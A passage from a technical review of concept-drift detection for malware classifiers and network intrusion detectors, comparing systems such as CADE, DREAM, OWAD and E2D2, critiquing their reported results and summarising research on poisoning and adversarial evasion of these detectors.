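| 95% | 94% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 30% | 0.05 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 55% | 55% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.29 |

Softmax confidence can't distinguish the first two apps. DREAM flags the second because its label depends on details that the autoencoder didn't preserve. MagNet also compared a classifier's outputs on an input and its reconstruction, but it trained its autoencoders without using the classifier.

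Agreement between the two predictions doesn't prove that an app is familiar. The autoencoder might reconstruct an unknown ransomware app as something like a harmless one. If the classifier had already labelled the original harmless with 95% confidence, it would probably give the reconstruction the same label, and the score would stay near 0.25. The same could happen if the autoencoder reconstructed the ransomware perfectly, which Bouman and Heskes showed is possible for some anomalies.

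### Does consulting the classifier help?

To test in-class drift, He and colleagues used 4,410 malicious and 43,641 harmless Android apps from 2015 to 2020. They counted an app as drifting if the classifier mislabelled it, so the AUC measures how well each detector ranked the classifier's mistakes above its correct answers.

| Year | Softmax confidence | Transcendent | CADE | HCC, adapted | DREAM |
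|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.631 | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.754 |
| 2017 | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.686 | 0.649 | 0.781 |
| 2018 | 0.600 | 0.587 | 0.739 | 0.605 | 0.866 |
| 2019 | 0.696 | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.719 | 0.791 |
| 2020 | 0.662 | 0.599 | 0.487 | 0.654 | 0.763 |
| Average | 0.647 | 0.660 | 0.645 | 0.667 | 0.791 |

He et al. point out that CADE came last of the four existing methods and conclude that a detector has to take the classifier into account. The four averages are too close to support that conclusion on their own. Softmax confidence, which uses only the classifier, beat CADE by just 0.002. CADE was well ahead of the other three in 2018 but did worse than guessing in 2020.

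A further experiment gives better support. HCC normally includes its own classifier, so He and colleagues had to adapt it to monitor a separate one. Their first version used a substitute classifier, and the contrastive part of the detector's score reached an average AUC of 0.623. When they connected the detector to the real classifier through an autoencoder, that part reached 0.690. The whole system improved from 0.667 to 0.731, although some of that gain came from a change to the uncertainty score. DREAM still did better, at 0.791, which means that given one of the classifier's mistakes and one of its correct answers, it ranked them in the wrong order about one time in five.

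For new-class drift, the researchers repeated CADE's procedure of leaving out one family at a time. They used the eight Drebin families and eight newer ones from the MalRadar collection, with three neural classifiers. The first classifier takes the presence or absence of Android features as input, the second takes patterns of calls between software packages, and the third takes the app's raw instructions. They did not test HCC because its loss needs harmless apps, and these collections contained only malware.

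| Improvement in DREAM's AUC over | Drebin | MalRadar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcendent | 11.95% | 10.98% | 11.5% |
| CADE | 15.64% | 8.33% | 12.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 12.4% | 14.7% | 13.6% |

Kong, Zhao and Jackson (2025) give the same three averages in *Combating Concept Drift*, a set of slides about the 2025 conference version of DREAM. The percentages appear to be relative, so a 12% improvement would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.90.

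The averages hide how much CADE's results depended on the classifier. With the simplest classifier, which uses the same kind of features as CADE's original experiments, CADE did about as well as DREAM on both collections. With the more complex features, its performance fell by as much as 26.5%. He and colleagues attribute the fall to CADE's independence from the classifier. But the fall must come from the features, since CADE doesn't use the classifier and this test counts a sample as drifting if its family was left out, whatever the classifier predicts. The more complex features were presumably harder for CADE's autoencoder to compress into a useful latent space. DREAM also had behaviour labels that CADE lacked, so the comparison doesn't show how much of DREAM's lead came from consulting the classifier.

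Relying on the classifier can also be a weakness. The classifier based on package calls was less accurate than the simplest one even on its training data, and both Transcendent and softmax confidence performed poorly with it. DREAM was more stable, which He and colleagues attribute to its contrastive learning.

### Letting analysts correct behaviours as well as labels

An analyst who examines a flagged app learns much more than its family name, but ordinary retraining uses only the name. DREAM also lets the analyst correct the app's behaviour labels. For an app from the GhostCtrl family, for example, the analyst could record that it steals private data, abuses text messages and calls, allows remote control and demands ransoms. DREAM then updates the classifier and the detector together, with a shared penalty when the classifier's predictions for an app and its reconstruction differ.

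DREAM adapts CADE's explanation method to show the analyst where to look. It searches for latent units to replace, rather than input features, so an explanation can name a behaviour such as remote control instead of listing dozens of permissions. DREAM can also give explanations in terms of individual features. In a test of these feature-level explanations, DREAM and CADE both reduced the latent distance to the reference sample by 97%, but the samples that CADE altered still had fairly high drift scores. On average, 17% of the training samples in the predicted class scored as high or higher, compared with 33% for the samples that DREAM altered. This comparison uses DREAM's own drift score, which its search is designed to reduce, but it shows that moving a sample close to a known class may not make the classifier treat it as normal.

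The table shows the classifier's F1 after an update on the Drebin families, using the simplest classifier.

| Apps the analyst labels | Family labels only | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.805 |
| 20 | 0.528 | 0.928 |
| 40 | 0.886 | 0.956 |
| 100 | 0.923 | 0.975 |

DREAM needed 20 labelled apps to reach 90% accuracy, while retraining on family labels needed 100. Kong and colleagues report 19 and 84 for the conference version.

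The gains at the smallest budgets probably exaggerate the value of the behaviour labels. With ten apps, the ordinary method left the classifier with an accuracy of only 17%, whereas a neural classifier with no update averaged 62% in a similar test by Yang and colleagues. Retraining apparently damaged the classifier, perhaps because adding a class meant resetting its output layer to random values. An operator would do better to leave such a classifier alone until more labels were available. With 100 labels the advantage is smaller but still useful, although it was only 0.018 for the package-call classifier on MalRadar (0.839 against 0.821).

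The experiments also simplify the analyst's work. The behaviour labels came from threat reports about whole families, so every sample in a family got the same labels. A real analyst would have to work out what each app does, and two variants of the same family may behave differently.

Other papers also argue that retraining on a few new labels is inefficient. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (2025) argues that the model should learn features that stay consistent before and after the drift and stop relying on those that have disappeared. *DRMD* combines the tasks more closely than HCC or DREAM by using reinforcement learning to train a single agent that either classifies an app or sends it for manual labelling.

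### SEED: training with a fifth of the labels

The monthly budgets in HCC's experiments don't include the first year's training data, roughly 30,000 apps that all need labels. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 80 samples a day for one analyst. At that rate, one analyst would need more than a year to label the first year's apps.

A contrastive loss is especially sensitive to missing labels because it needs them for both samples in a pair. If a random 20% of samples have labels, only about 4% of pairs are usable. Amalapuram and colleagues tested the effect on AndroZoo and on BODMAS, a collection of about 134,000 Windows programs. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for malware, averaged over later months.

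| Collection | HCC, all training labels | HCC, 20% of training labels | SEED, 20% of training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
| AndroZoo | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |

SEED avoids the contrastive loss. For each unlabelled sample, it looks for a similar labelled sample in its store. It first projects the unlabelled sample's latent representation onto the main directions in which the stored samples vary, then searches within a limited angle. If it finds a match, it trains the classifier to give both samples the same prediction. Otherwise, it skips the unlabelled sample. On the older APIGraph apps, SEED performed only about as well as HCC. Amalapuram and colleagues suggest that HCC does well when malware families resemble one another, as they seem to in APIGraph, and less well when they don't.

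To select new apps for labelling, they first chose those furthest from the stored samples. Most turned out to be harmless, and training on them biased the classifier and made it worse at finding malware. They think this happened because harmless apps also drift and greatly outnumber malware. Choosing the closest apps worked better, half of them nearest the harmless group and half nearest the malicious one. Unusual apps are not necessarily useful for training, which may also explain why CADE's selection performed so badly for Chen and colleagues.

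CADE scored lower than HCC in these tests too. Even with all the training labels, it scored 0.667 on AndroZoo and 0.894 on APIGraph, against 0.879 and 0.958 for HCC. Neither system was designed for month-by-month training, so Amalapuram and colleagues had to adapt both.

### Monitoring the latent space of an intrusion detector

A monitor can use the classifier's own latent space without an autoencoder or any new labels. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* for DriftXpert, a neural network that classifies network traffic as benign or an attack. Its last layer computes the prediction as a weighted sum of the latent features, so any drift that changes a prediction must first change those features.

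DriftXpert freezes the encoder and groups the latent representations of older traffic into clusters. It sets a distance limit at the mean distance to the cluster centre plus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation. Anything beyond that limit is an outlier. For each cluster, it then compares two periods:

outlier ratio = (share of outliers in recent traffic) / (share of outliers in older traffic)

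In one cluster from a public collection, 686 of 4,277 older samples (16%) were outliers. In the drifted traffic, 15,727 of 21,331 samples (74%) were outliers, 4.6 times the earlier rate. DriftXpert reports drift in a window of traffic, so an operator can use it to decide when to update the classifier, but unlike CADE, it does not score each input.

Zha and colleagues found at least one cluster with a ratio well above 1 in all four of their tests. Every test contained drift, so the results don't give a false alarm rate. Some of the ratios rest on very few samples. The largest, 297, compares 4,298 outliers among 38,978 recent samples with a single outlier among 2,696 older ones, and a second older outlier would have halved it. The researchers describe any ratio above 1 as evidence of drift, but chance will often push a ratio above 1 when nothing has changed. They leave the threshold to the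 operator.

The monitor can also miss the same attacks as the classifier. If the encoder places a new attack in the middle of a benign cluster, the classifier labels it benign and the outlier ratio doesn't rise.

Drift can be detected without labels, but updating the classifier afterward requires them. In one test with new types of attack, training the classifier further on recent traffic let it catch 98% of the new attacks but only 10% of the old ones. DriftXpert limits how far the latent features can move during the update. With this limit, the classifier caught 99% of the new attacks and 75% of the old ones, so it still lost a substantial share of its ability to detect old attacks.

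### What each system needs

| System | Labels | What it must keep for scoring new inputs | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | Class of every training sample | Centroids and spread of each class | None |
| HCC | Harmless or malicious, plus malware family | Training samples or their latent representations, with labels | Replaces the classifier |
| DREAM | Class, plus behaviours where known | No training data | Predictions on apps and their reconstructions |
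| SEED | A fifth of the training data, then a monthly selection | A store of labelled samples | Replaces the classifier |
| DriftXpert | None for detection, but labels for updates | Cluster centres, distance limit and earlier outlier rate | Latent features |

He et al. object to systems that need the training set after deployment, because storing it on many local machines takes space and creates a security risk. This objection applies more to HCC than to CADE. DREAM needs no stored training data, and Kong et al. report that it takes 0.57 milliseconds per sample, compared with 1.89 for CADE.

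DREAM requires a classifier that gradients can pass through, because its autoencoder uses those gradients during training to learn which details matter to the classifier. The three neural networks in the experiments meet this requirement, but a classifier built from ordinary decision trees does not, nor does a commercial service that returns only a label. CADE can monitor both if the operator has labelled training data and the input features.

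## OWAD: when normal data change and the anomaly detector goes out of date

CADE, HCC and DREAM learn from labelled malware, but many intrusion detectors train only on normal data. These are often autoencoders with a threshold on reconstruction error, like MagNet's first detector. Such a detector goes out of date when legitimate behaviour changes, but not when a new kind of attack appears, since it never learned any attacks. A software update, a new device or a change in how people use a system can increase the reconstruction errors of harmless data. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) call such a change normality shift in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*. Their system, OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection), tests for this shift, selects the samples that account for it so an analyst can label them, and updates the detector.

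### False alarms from a fixed threshold

Suppose an autoencoder monitors 10,000 normal connections a day, and 1% of them exceed the threshold of 0.5. A software update then changes the format of one connection in five and adds 0.3 to the error of each. Every changed connection whose error used to be above 0.2 now raises an alarm. If that applies to 60% of them, the daily total rises from 100 false alarms to 1,280:

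| Connections | Number per day | Share above 0.5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| After it, unchanged format | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| After it, changed format | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |

Raising the threshold to 0.8 would bring the total back to 100 or fewer, but the detector would then miss an attack with an error of 0.6. Retraining on recent traffic would be better if that traffic is harmless. The detector can't determine this by itself, because a harmless new connection and an attack may both have an error of 0.7. Han and colleagues conclude that some labelling is inevitable, so OWAD is designed to need little of it.

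*CAShift* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on cloud systems, found that normality shift also significantly affected existing detectors that use system logs rather than network traffic.

### Testing for a shift

OWAD looks for a change in the detector's outputs, because comparing distributions of raw data with hundreds of features is impractical. It first calibrates each output by converting it into a percentile among old normal samples. In Han and colleagues' example, a detector gives four normal samples the scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, where higher means more normal, and calibration converts these to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For an autoencoder, the calibrated value is the share of old normal samples with a lower reconstruction error. OWAD fits this conversion with isotonic regression, which finds the closest-fitting curve that never reverses the order of the scores.

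Without calibration, a shift may not show up in a histogram of the scores. If all the scores lie between 0.9 and 1 and the histogram has five equal bins from 0 to 1, every score falls in the top bin both before and after the shift. Calibration spreads the old scores evenly, with about 20% in each bin.

OWAD then compares the old histogram P with the new histogram Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which was also part of MagNet's output comparison. Suppose the new connections fall into the five bins in shares of 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 45%. The divergence from the even old histogram is then 0.17. To find out whether chance could explain a difference this large, OWAD runs a permutation test. It pools the old and new scores, shuffles them, splits them into two groups again, and recalculates the divergence. After N shuffles,

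p = (1 + number of shuffles with a divergence of at least 0.17) / (1 + N)

If none of 1,000 shuffles reaches 0.17, p is about 0.001. If 400 do, p is 0.40. OWAD reports a shift when p is below 0.05.

In trials on network traffic and system logs, Han and colleagues found that the test detected both shifts with calibration but neither without it. They also mistakenly treat a high p-value on unshifted data as a sign of a better method. When there is no shift, a valid test should produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

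The new samples are unlabelled at this stage, so a burst of attacks can also produce a low p-value. A positive result means only that the data have changed.

### Choosing samples and updating the detector

OWAD next looks for a mixture of old and new samples that reproduces the new distribution. It gives every sample a mask value m between 0 and 1, as CADE's explanation module does for the features of a single sample. The search minimises

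D(new histogram ‖ histogram of selected samples) + λ₁ · labelling cost + λ₂ · indecision

The labelling term rises when OWAD drops an old sample or selects a new one, because analysts have already checked the old samples. The last term should push each mask value towards 0 or 1. The formula printed in the paper lacks a minus sign and would push the values towards one half, so a reimplementation needs to reverse the term's sign.

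The paper's small example has five old samples and five new ones. OWAD keeps three of the old samples and selects two of the new ones, so an analyst has to label two samples instead of five. It discards old samples that represent behaviour no longer common and selects new ones that represent behaviour that has recently appeared. OWAD also selects every new sample whose score lies outside the old range, which could add a lot of labelling after a large shift.

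The analyst removes any attacks from the selection, and OWAD trains the detector on what remains. Training only on recent data would make the detector forget older behaviour that is still normal. OWAD therefore adds a penalty to the detector's usual loss L:

L′ = L + λ₃ · Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θ*ᵢ − θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is a parameter before the update, θ*ᵢ is its new value, and Ωᵢ measures how much the old knowledge depends on it. Suppose two parameters have Ω values of 4 and 0.1. With λ₃ = 1, moving each by 0.5 costs 1 for the first and 0.025 for the second, so training mostly changes the second. OWAD calculates the importance from the old samples:

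Ωᵢ = average of m · (∂ℓ/∂θᵢ)²

where ℓ is the squared length of the detector's output. The mask m gives little weight to old samples that no longer fit the new distribution. An old sample with a mask of 0.1 counts one ninth as much as one with a mask of 0.9, so the detector can forget outdated behaviour more easily than behaviour that is still current.

### Experiments on traffic, logs and logins

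Han and colleagues tested OWAD with three existing detectors:

| Task | Detector | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | KitNET, a group of autoencoders | Kyoto University traffic, trained on 2007 and tested on 2011 to 2015 |
| Log anomalies | DeepLog, which predicts the next log entry | 214 days of supercomputer logs |
| Lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads between machines | An autoencoder that examines connections between users and machines | 58 days of logins at Los Alamos National Laboratory |

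They randomly split the data from each later period into one half for updating and one for testing. They compared OWAD with methods including Transcendent, CADE and retraining on the samples the detector was least certain about. CADE needs at least two classes, so they gave it old anomalies as well as normal data, and labelled the new samples it ranked furthest from both classes. Yang and colleagues did not design CADE for this task.

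The table shows results after one update in the first later period, when each method could label at most 30% of the samples available for updating. Each cell gives the score in the first later period, then the third. Scores are AUC for traffic and logins and F1 for logs.

| Method | Traffic | Logs | Logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain samples, retraining | 0.85, 0.72 | 0.82, 0.40 | 0.78, 0.77 |
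| CADE's selection, retraining | 0.82, 0.73 | Not tested | 0.78, 0.77 |
| Transcendent's selection, retraining | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.78, 0.77 |
| OWAD's selection, retraining | 0.87, 0.74 | 0.83, 0.50 | 0.79, 0.78 |
| OWAD's selection and update | 0.88, 0.75 | 0.89, 0.65 | 0.79, 0.81 |

OWAD did best throughout, but its advantage was large only on the logs. On traffic, its selection beat CADE's by 0.05 in 2011 and by only 0.01 in 2013. CADE selects the most unusual samples, which don't represent most of the current normal traffic well. CADE's selections had also worked poorly for retraining in the malware tests by Chen and colleagues.

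The log scores are less certain than they look. Elsewhere in the paper, the same test gives OWAD an F1 of 0.82 in the first period instead of 0.89, and gives retraining 0.74 instead of 0.82. OWAD's lead is about the same either way. The error counts that go with the lower scores are also informative:

| Method on logs | False alarms, first period | Missed anomalies, first period | False alarms, third period | Missed anomalies, third period |
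|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 6,585 | 39 |
| Least certain samples, retraining | 2,238 | 233 | 6,213 | 28 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 2,519 | 35 |

OWAD's main advantage was that it removed false alarms, although thousands remained. Han and colleagues describe it as the only method that reduced both false alarms and missed anomalies, but retraining also reduced both in the third period.

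The OWAD paper considered it enough to label 10% of the traffic, 30% of the logs and 5% of the logins. For the traffic, that meant labelling 5,000 connections once a year. Many log entries were identical, so the 30% contained fewer than a thousand distinct entries in the first period. With a 10% budget on traffic, updating the detector with samples selected by CADE made it perform worse than not updating it. Some competing methods outperformed OWAD when nearly all the samples had labels, but few operators could label that many.

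### The power-grid trial

Han and colleagues also tried OWAD on the security logs of a Chinese power company's control system. They collected tens of millions of entries from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks, ran DeepLog separately on each device, and reported results for three representative devices. They updated the detectors for devices B and C in week 9 and tested them again in week 18.

| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, after OWAD's update |
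|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The update removed 91% of the false alarms on device B and 97% on device C. The selected entries also helped analysts find the causes. Device B had a very different number of users and different use of a file-transfer service. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started. Labelling and explaining about 200 entries from one device took an operator half an hour.

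The trial had no known attacks, so it can't show whether the updated detectors would still have caught one, and even a detector that accepted everything would have removed all the false alarms.

OWAD's test can miss a large rise in false alarms. On Device A, they rose more than fivefold, yet the test found no shift (p = 0.257 in week 18). Alarms come from the most extreme scores, but each of the test's five bins covers about a fifth of the old data. If the alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the share of samples in the most suspicious bin might rise only from 20% to 20.4%. An operator should therefore watch the number of alarms as well as the p-value.

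### Identifying the features that changed

OWAD shows an analyst which samples changed, but the analyst still has to work out what is different about them. Nugraha and Bauschert (2026), in *E2D2*, monitor the features responsible for an autoencoder's errors. For each connection, they calculate how much each feature contributes to the reconstruction error. They then take the median contribution in each window of 500 connections and compare it with a reference from the start of the stream:

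zⱼ = (current median − reference median) / reference MAD

A feature with a reference median of 0.2, a reference MAD of 0.1 and a current median of 0.7 has a z of 5. E2D2 limits each z to between −10 and 10 and sets a minimum for the MAD, so that tiny variations can't produce huge scores. The drift score for the window is either the largest absolute z or the average of the largest quarter.

Nugraha and Bauschert simulated four kinds of drift in five collections of network traffic. The best version of E2D2 reached an average F1 of 0.85 once they required three suspicious windows in a row for an alarm, but it still raised false alarms in about 30% of the windows without drift. A simpler method based on principal component analysis did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.87 and false alarms in 25% of such windows, so the main reason to use E2D2 is its explanations.

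Those explanations usually named one or two features, which accounted for 88% to 93% of the shift E2D2 measured. To check the explanations independently, the researchers compared the named features with the five they had altered. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The last column below gives the average similarity E2D2 would have reached if every feature it named had been one of the five.

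| Simulated drift | Features named, average | Jaccard similarity | If all were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change in normal traffic | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Sudden change in normal traffic | 2.0 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Change in attack traffic | 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The named features were mostly right for gradual changes but much less reliable for changes in attacks. Some of the other features might still have mattered, because changing one input can affect how the autoencoder reconstructs the rest. An analyst can use the list as a starting point but shouldn't assume it gives the cause.

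### Updating without an analyst

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) builds on OWAD but replaces the human labelling with an autoencoder that labels the new traffic. The method keeps OWAD's shift test and a modified version of its sample selection. The autoencoder learns from labelled normal traffic and attacks, using a contrastive loss. It labels a new connection "normal" if the connection's similarity to the average normal connection is more typical of normal traffic than of attacks. During the update, the new model must also preserve which connections the old model treated as similar.

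They report F1 scores up to 11.72% better than OWAD's, but their detector, unlike OWAD's, had learned from labelled attacks. In one of the two main tests, they also had to generate all but 24,919 of the 1,270,155 later normal connections. They generated these from the real ones before dividing the data for updating and testing, so the test connections may have been unusually similar to the ones used in the update.

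*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) describes VAE++ESDD, a system that uses no labels. It runs ten variational autoencoders and continually trains each on a different-sized window of recent data, between 1,000 and 3,000 samples. A shorter window lets a model adapt sooner but makes it less stable. Each model's threshold is the mean loss in its window plus one standard deviation, and a sample counts as an anomaly if any of the ten models flags it.

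Each model also compares its losses on about 200 recent samples with its losses on an older reference set. It uses the Mann–Whitney test, which pools the two sets and ranks them. With n samples in each set, and R as the sum of one set's ranks,

U = n² + n(n + 1)/2 − R

If the older losses are 1, 2 and 3 and the recent ones are 4, 5 and 6, the two sets are completely separated and the two values of U are 9 and 0. If the sets were thoroughly mixed, both values would be near 4.5. When a p-value falls below 0.01, the system starts a warning and begins to store new samples. If all ten models reach a p-value below 0.001, the system discards them and trains ten new ones on the stored samples. Requiring all ten to agree reduces the risk of discarding a good detector because of one false alarm.

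The researchers tested VAE++ESDD on ten data streams, most of which had artificial drift. They measured the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and specificity. Specificity is the share of normal samples that raise no alarm.

| Stream | G-mean without drift tests | G-mean with drift tests | Specificity with drift tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.677 | 0.817 | 0.700 |
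| Handwritten digits, 0 against the rest | 0.680 | 0.825 | 0.670 |
| Card fraud | 0.814 | 0.821 | 0.944 |
| Heart rhythms | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.886 |

The drift tests helped a lot in the first two streams and hardly at all in the last two. A system with a good G-mean can still raise many false alarms. With anomalies making up 1% of the forest data, the system would find about 86 of the 100 anomalies in 10,000 samples but raise 2,970 false alarms. None of the ten streams contained network attacks.

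### When the detector learns from an attack

Updating a detector to accept harmless new behaviour can also make it accept an attack. Even if the detector is retrained only on data that raised no alarm, an attacker may be able to introduce changes small enough to pass, wait for the detector to be retrained on them, and then go a little further. Each step looks normal to the updated detector, even though the original detector would have flagged the final behaviour.

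Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested this danger on autoencoders that monitor industrial equipment and retrain only on data that raised no alarm. With data from a small water-treatment plant, they could not make the detector accept any of ten recorded attacks at full strength. Weaker versions of some attacks succeeded, but not after the researchers added related sensors or lowered the threshold. Physical laws make such attacks harder, because a false water level must also agree with the measured flow. Network traffic has fewer such constraints, so the result may not apply there. Even for industrial systems, however, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) concluded that gradual changes can compromise a detector retrained only on data without alarms.

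OWAD's main protection against a slow attack is the analyst, who checks every new sample before it enters the training data. Its reference data also stay the same until an update, so small changes can add up and eventually trigger the test. But each update makes the accepted samples part of the next reference. If the analyst mistakes one stage of the attack for legitimate activity, the next stage will look less unusual. Han and colleagues left labelling errors and attacks on OWAD to future work.

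E2D2 avoids the danger by leaving the detector unchanged. E2D2 compares every window with the start of the stream, so a slow change can keep raising the drift score. The operator still has to decide whether to retrain, and the list of features may help them tell a software update from an attack.

The system by Mousavipour and colleagues has no such check. If its autoencoder labels an early stage of an attack as normal, the update can treat that label as correct. VAE++ESDD trains even on recent samples it has flagged, because it assumes most recent samples are normal. A few isolated attacks may do little harm, but a sustained attack could fill the training window. In three of the artificial streams, the normal and anomalous regions swap places when drift occurs, so the system has to start accepting what it previously flagged. Without labels, it can't distinguish such a change from an attack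 that supplies most of the data.

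## Adversarial samples and CADE: what the tests found

The CADE paper contains no tests on adversarial samples. Yang and colleagues put them out of scope and left to future work whether an attacker could disguise a drifting sample as a member of a known class. Any claim that CADE catches adversarial samples therefore depends on the little later work there is, and the most detailed test appeared only in August 2026.

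Yang and colleagues noticed that CADE's explanation module resembles an evasion attack, because both search for changes that would make an unusual sample look ordinary. The module succeeded in moving FakeDoc samples into a known class, but this doesn't show that malware could be changed the same way and still work, because the module may replace features the malware needs.

### The first tests

*Detecting Adversarial Malware Examples as Concept Drift* (2021), a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested CADE alongside several Android malware classifiers. Some of its attacks changed only an app's list of features, and others changed the app itself. Although neither CADE nor the classifiers had been trained on adversarial samples, CADE flagged adversarial malware as drifting much more often than unaltered samples, even when the alterations were small.

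This is plausible for a monitor that learns to group each class tightly. Members of a malware family tend to share combinations of features, and an attack that adds features typical of harmless apps produces combinations found in neither group. The classifier may respond only to the added features, while CADE's encoder may place the sample between the classes.

The thesis also developed an adaptive attack in which the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and CADE. The attack evaded both at once by adding a median of only two features, so CADE can hardly have made the attacker's task much harder. MagNet also failed against adaptive attacks, but it forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes to each image.

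Only the thesis abstract appears to be public, and it gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or dataset names. "Much more often" could mean that CADE flagged 90% of the adversarial samples and 5% of the others, or 30% and 5%. In the second case, it would have missed most of the attacks. An operator can therefore conclude that CADE detects some adversarial samples, but can't estimate how many it would catch. The abstract also omits how often the adaptive attack succeeded, whether the median includes failed attempts, and whether the attack produced working apps.

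Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, compared CADE with their own detector on network traffic. They studied adversarial drift, their term for drift in which an attacker injects samples to mislead the drift detector. Like CADE, their detector uses a contrastive autoencoder, but it adds a second, geometric distance to the Euclidean one. Without an attack, the two systems performed fairly similarly. With two classes left out of training, CADE had an F1 of 0.90 and the new detector 0.94. With four left out, the scores were 0.70 and 0.81.

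Kuppa and Le-Khac report that their own detector remained stable when they injected adversarial samples, while the methods that had previously matched it deteriorated steeply. They single out CADE as having performed similarly before the attack. They plot the drops in performance without giving numbers, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the samples were added to the training data or the test data. These are different threats, since samples in the training data can change the monitor itself. Kuppa and Le-Khac were also proposing a rival to CADE, so their comparison is only weak evidence of how much an attack harms it.

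### Fooling the classifier and CADE together

Yang, Lie and Papernot at the University of Toronto tested the classifier and the monitor as a single defence. They counted an altered malware sample as a success for the attacker only if the classifier labelled it harmless and its drift score was lower than those of the 500 most drifted files in a real month of data. They assumed that an analyst would inspect those 500 files and block any malware among them.

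| | BODMAS (Windows) | AndroZoo (Android) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in the training data | 4,741 | 4,542 |
| Harmless files in the training data | 17,565 | 40,947 |
| Files in the later month | 6,212 | 4,103 |
| Share the analyst inspects | 8% | 12% |
| Features the attacker may change | 17 of 2,381 | At most 500 of 16,978 |

Inspecting 500 files is generous, since it would take one analyst more than six working days at the rate of 80 samples a day that the SEED paper cites. An operator who inspected fewer files would be easier to evade.

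The attacker in these tests knew a random 10% of the training files but had no access to the classifier or to CADE. The attacker could only add features to a program, because removing something might break it. The same alteration was used for all malware. Yang, Lie and Papernot averaged their results over 30 runs. They altered malware from the classifier's training set, which the classifier should recognise easily when unaltered. They report similar results for malware from the later month.

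When the attacker had to fool only the classifier, larger alterations generally worked better. On BODMAS, the success rate rose from 78% to 100% when the permitted alteration size quadrupled. On AndroZoo, it rose from 72% with 50 added features to 99% with 500. In both cases, the attacker designed the alterations against a stand-in classifier that it had trained on the known files.

CADE changed this pattern, in that enlarging an already large alteration could reduce the share of malware that got past both the classifier and CADE. Yang, Lie and Papernot explain that a large alteration creates feature values unlike anything in the training data. These values may push the classifier strongly towards labelling the file harmless, but CADE's encoder places the file far from the centroid of the harmless class.

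As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose the latent space is a line, with the harmless centroid at 0, the malware centroid at 10 and the classifier's boundary at 5. An alteration moves a typical malware sample toward the harmless centroid, and the analyst inspects any sample more than 3 units from both centroids.

| Size of alteration | New position | Classifier's label | Distance to nearest centroid | Result |
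|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Malicious | 4 | The classifier catches it |
| 9 | 1 | Harmless | 1 | It passes both |
| 15 | −5 | Harmless | 5 | CADE flags it |

The largest alteration is the most effective at evading the classifier because it moves the sample furthest past the decision boundary. But it also moves the sample beyond the region where harmless files lie, and an attacker has to place the sample inside that region to evade CADE as well.

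The same reasoning explains why alterations designed against a stand-in classifier lost their effect on the combined defence faster than those designed against a stand-in autoencoder. Any move deeper into the harmless side counts as progress against a classifier, even where there are no harmless files, whereas alterations designed against an autoencoder are meant to move a file towards the harmless centroid.

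On AndroZoo, combined success fell in some tests when the attacker added 100 features instead of 50, then rose at 200, when the attacker also had a wider selection of features to choose from. Yang, Lie and Papernot suggest that the narrower selection had too few features that made malware look harmless without also making it look strange.

The explanation is convincing, but the paper doesn't test it directly for evasion. It reports no latent distances for these samples and plots the combined success rates without giving the numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The researchers also rank files by the class-adjusted drift score, whereas the original system ranks them by distance, so their analyst may see different files.

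The decline at large sizes is not reassuring, because an attacker can choose whichever size works best, provided the stand-in models estimate it well enough. Each alteration in the Toronto tests also targeted either a classifier or an autoencoder, never both. The adaptive attack in the Karlsruhe thesis did target both, with full knowledge of them, and needed very few changes. The Toronto results therefore show how CADE can obstruct an attack that alters a sample too much, but they don't establish an upper limit on what a better attack could achieve.

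### Distance from a boundary

Yang, Lie and Papernot ran the same tests with Transcendent, which uses p-values to compare new samples with known ones. They gave it CADE's latent space but a different measure of how typical a sample is. They trained a support vector machine to separate malware from harmless files in that space and used each sample's distance from the boundary as the measure. The further a sample lies on the harmless side, the more typical of harmless files it appears.

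In the toy example, suppose the harmless training files are spread evenly between −2 and 2, so they lie 3 to 7 units from the boundary at 5.

| Size of alteration | Distance past the boundary | Harmless files no further past it | Transcendent's p-value | CADE's distance to nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 25% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 15 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 5 |

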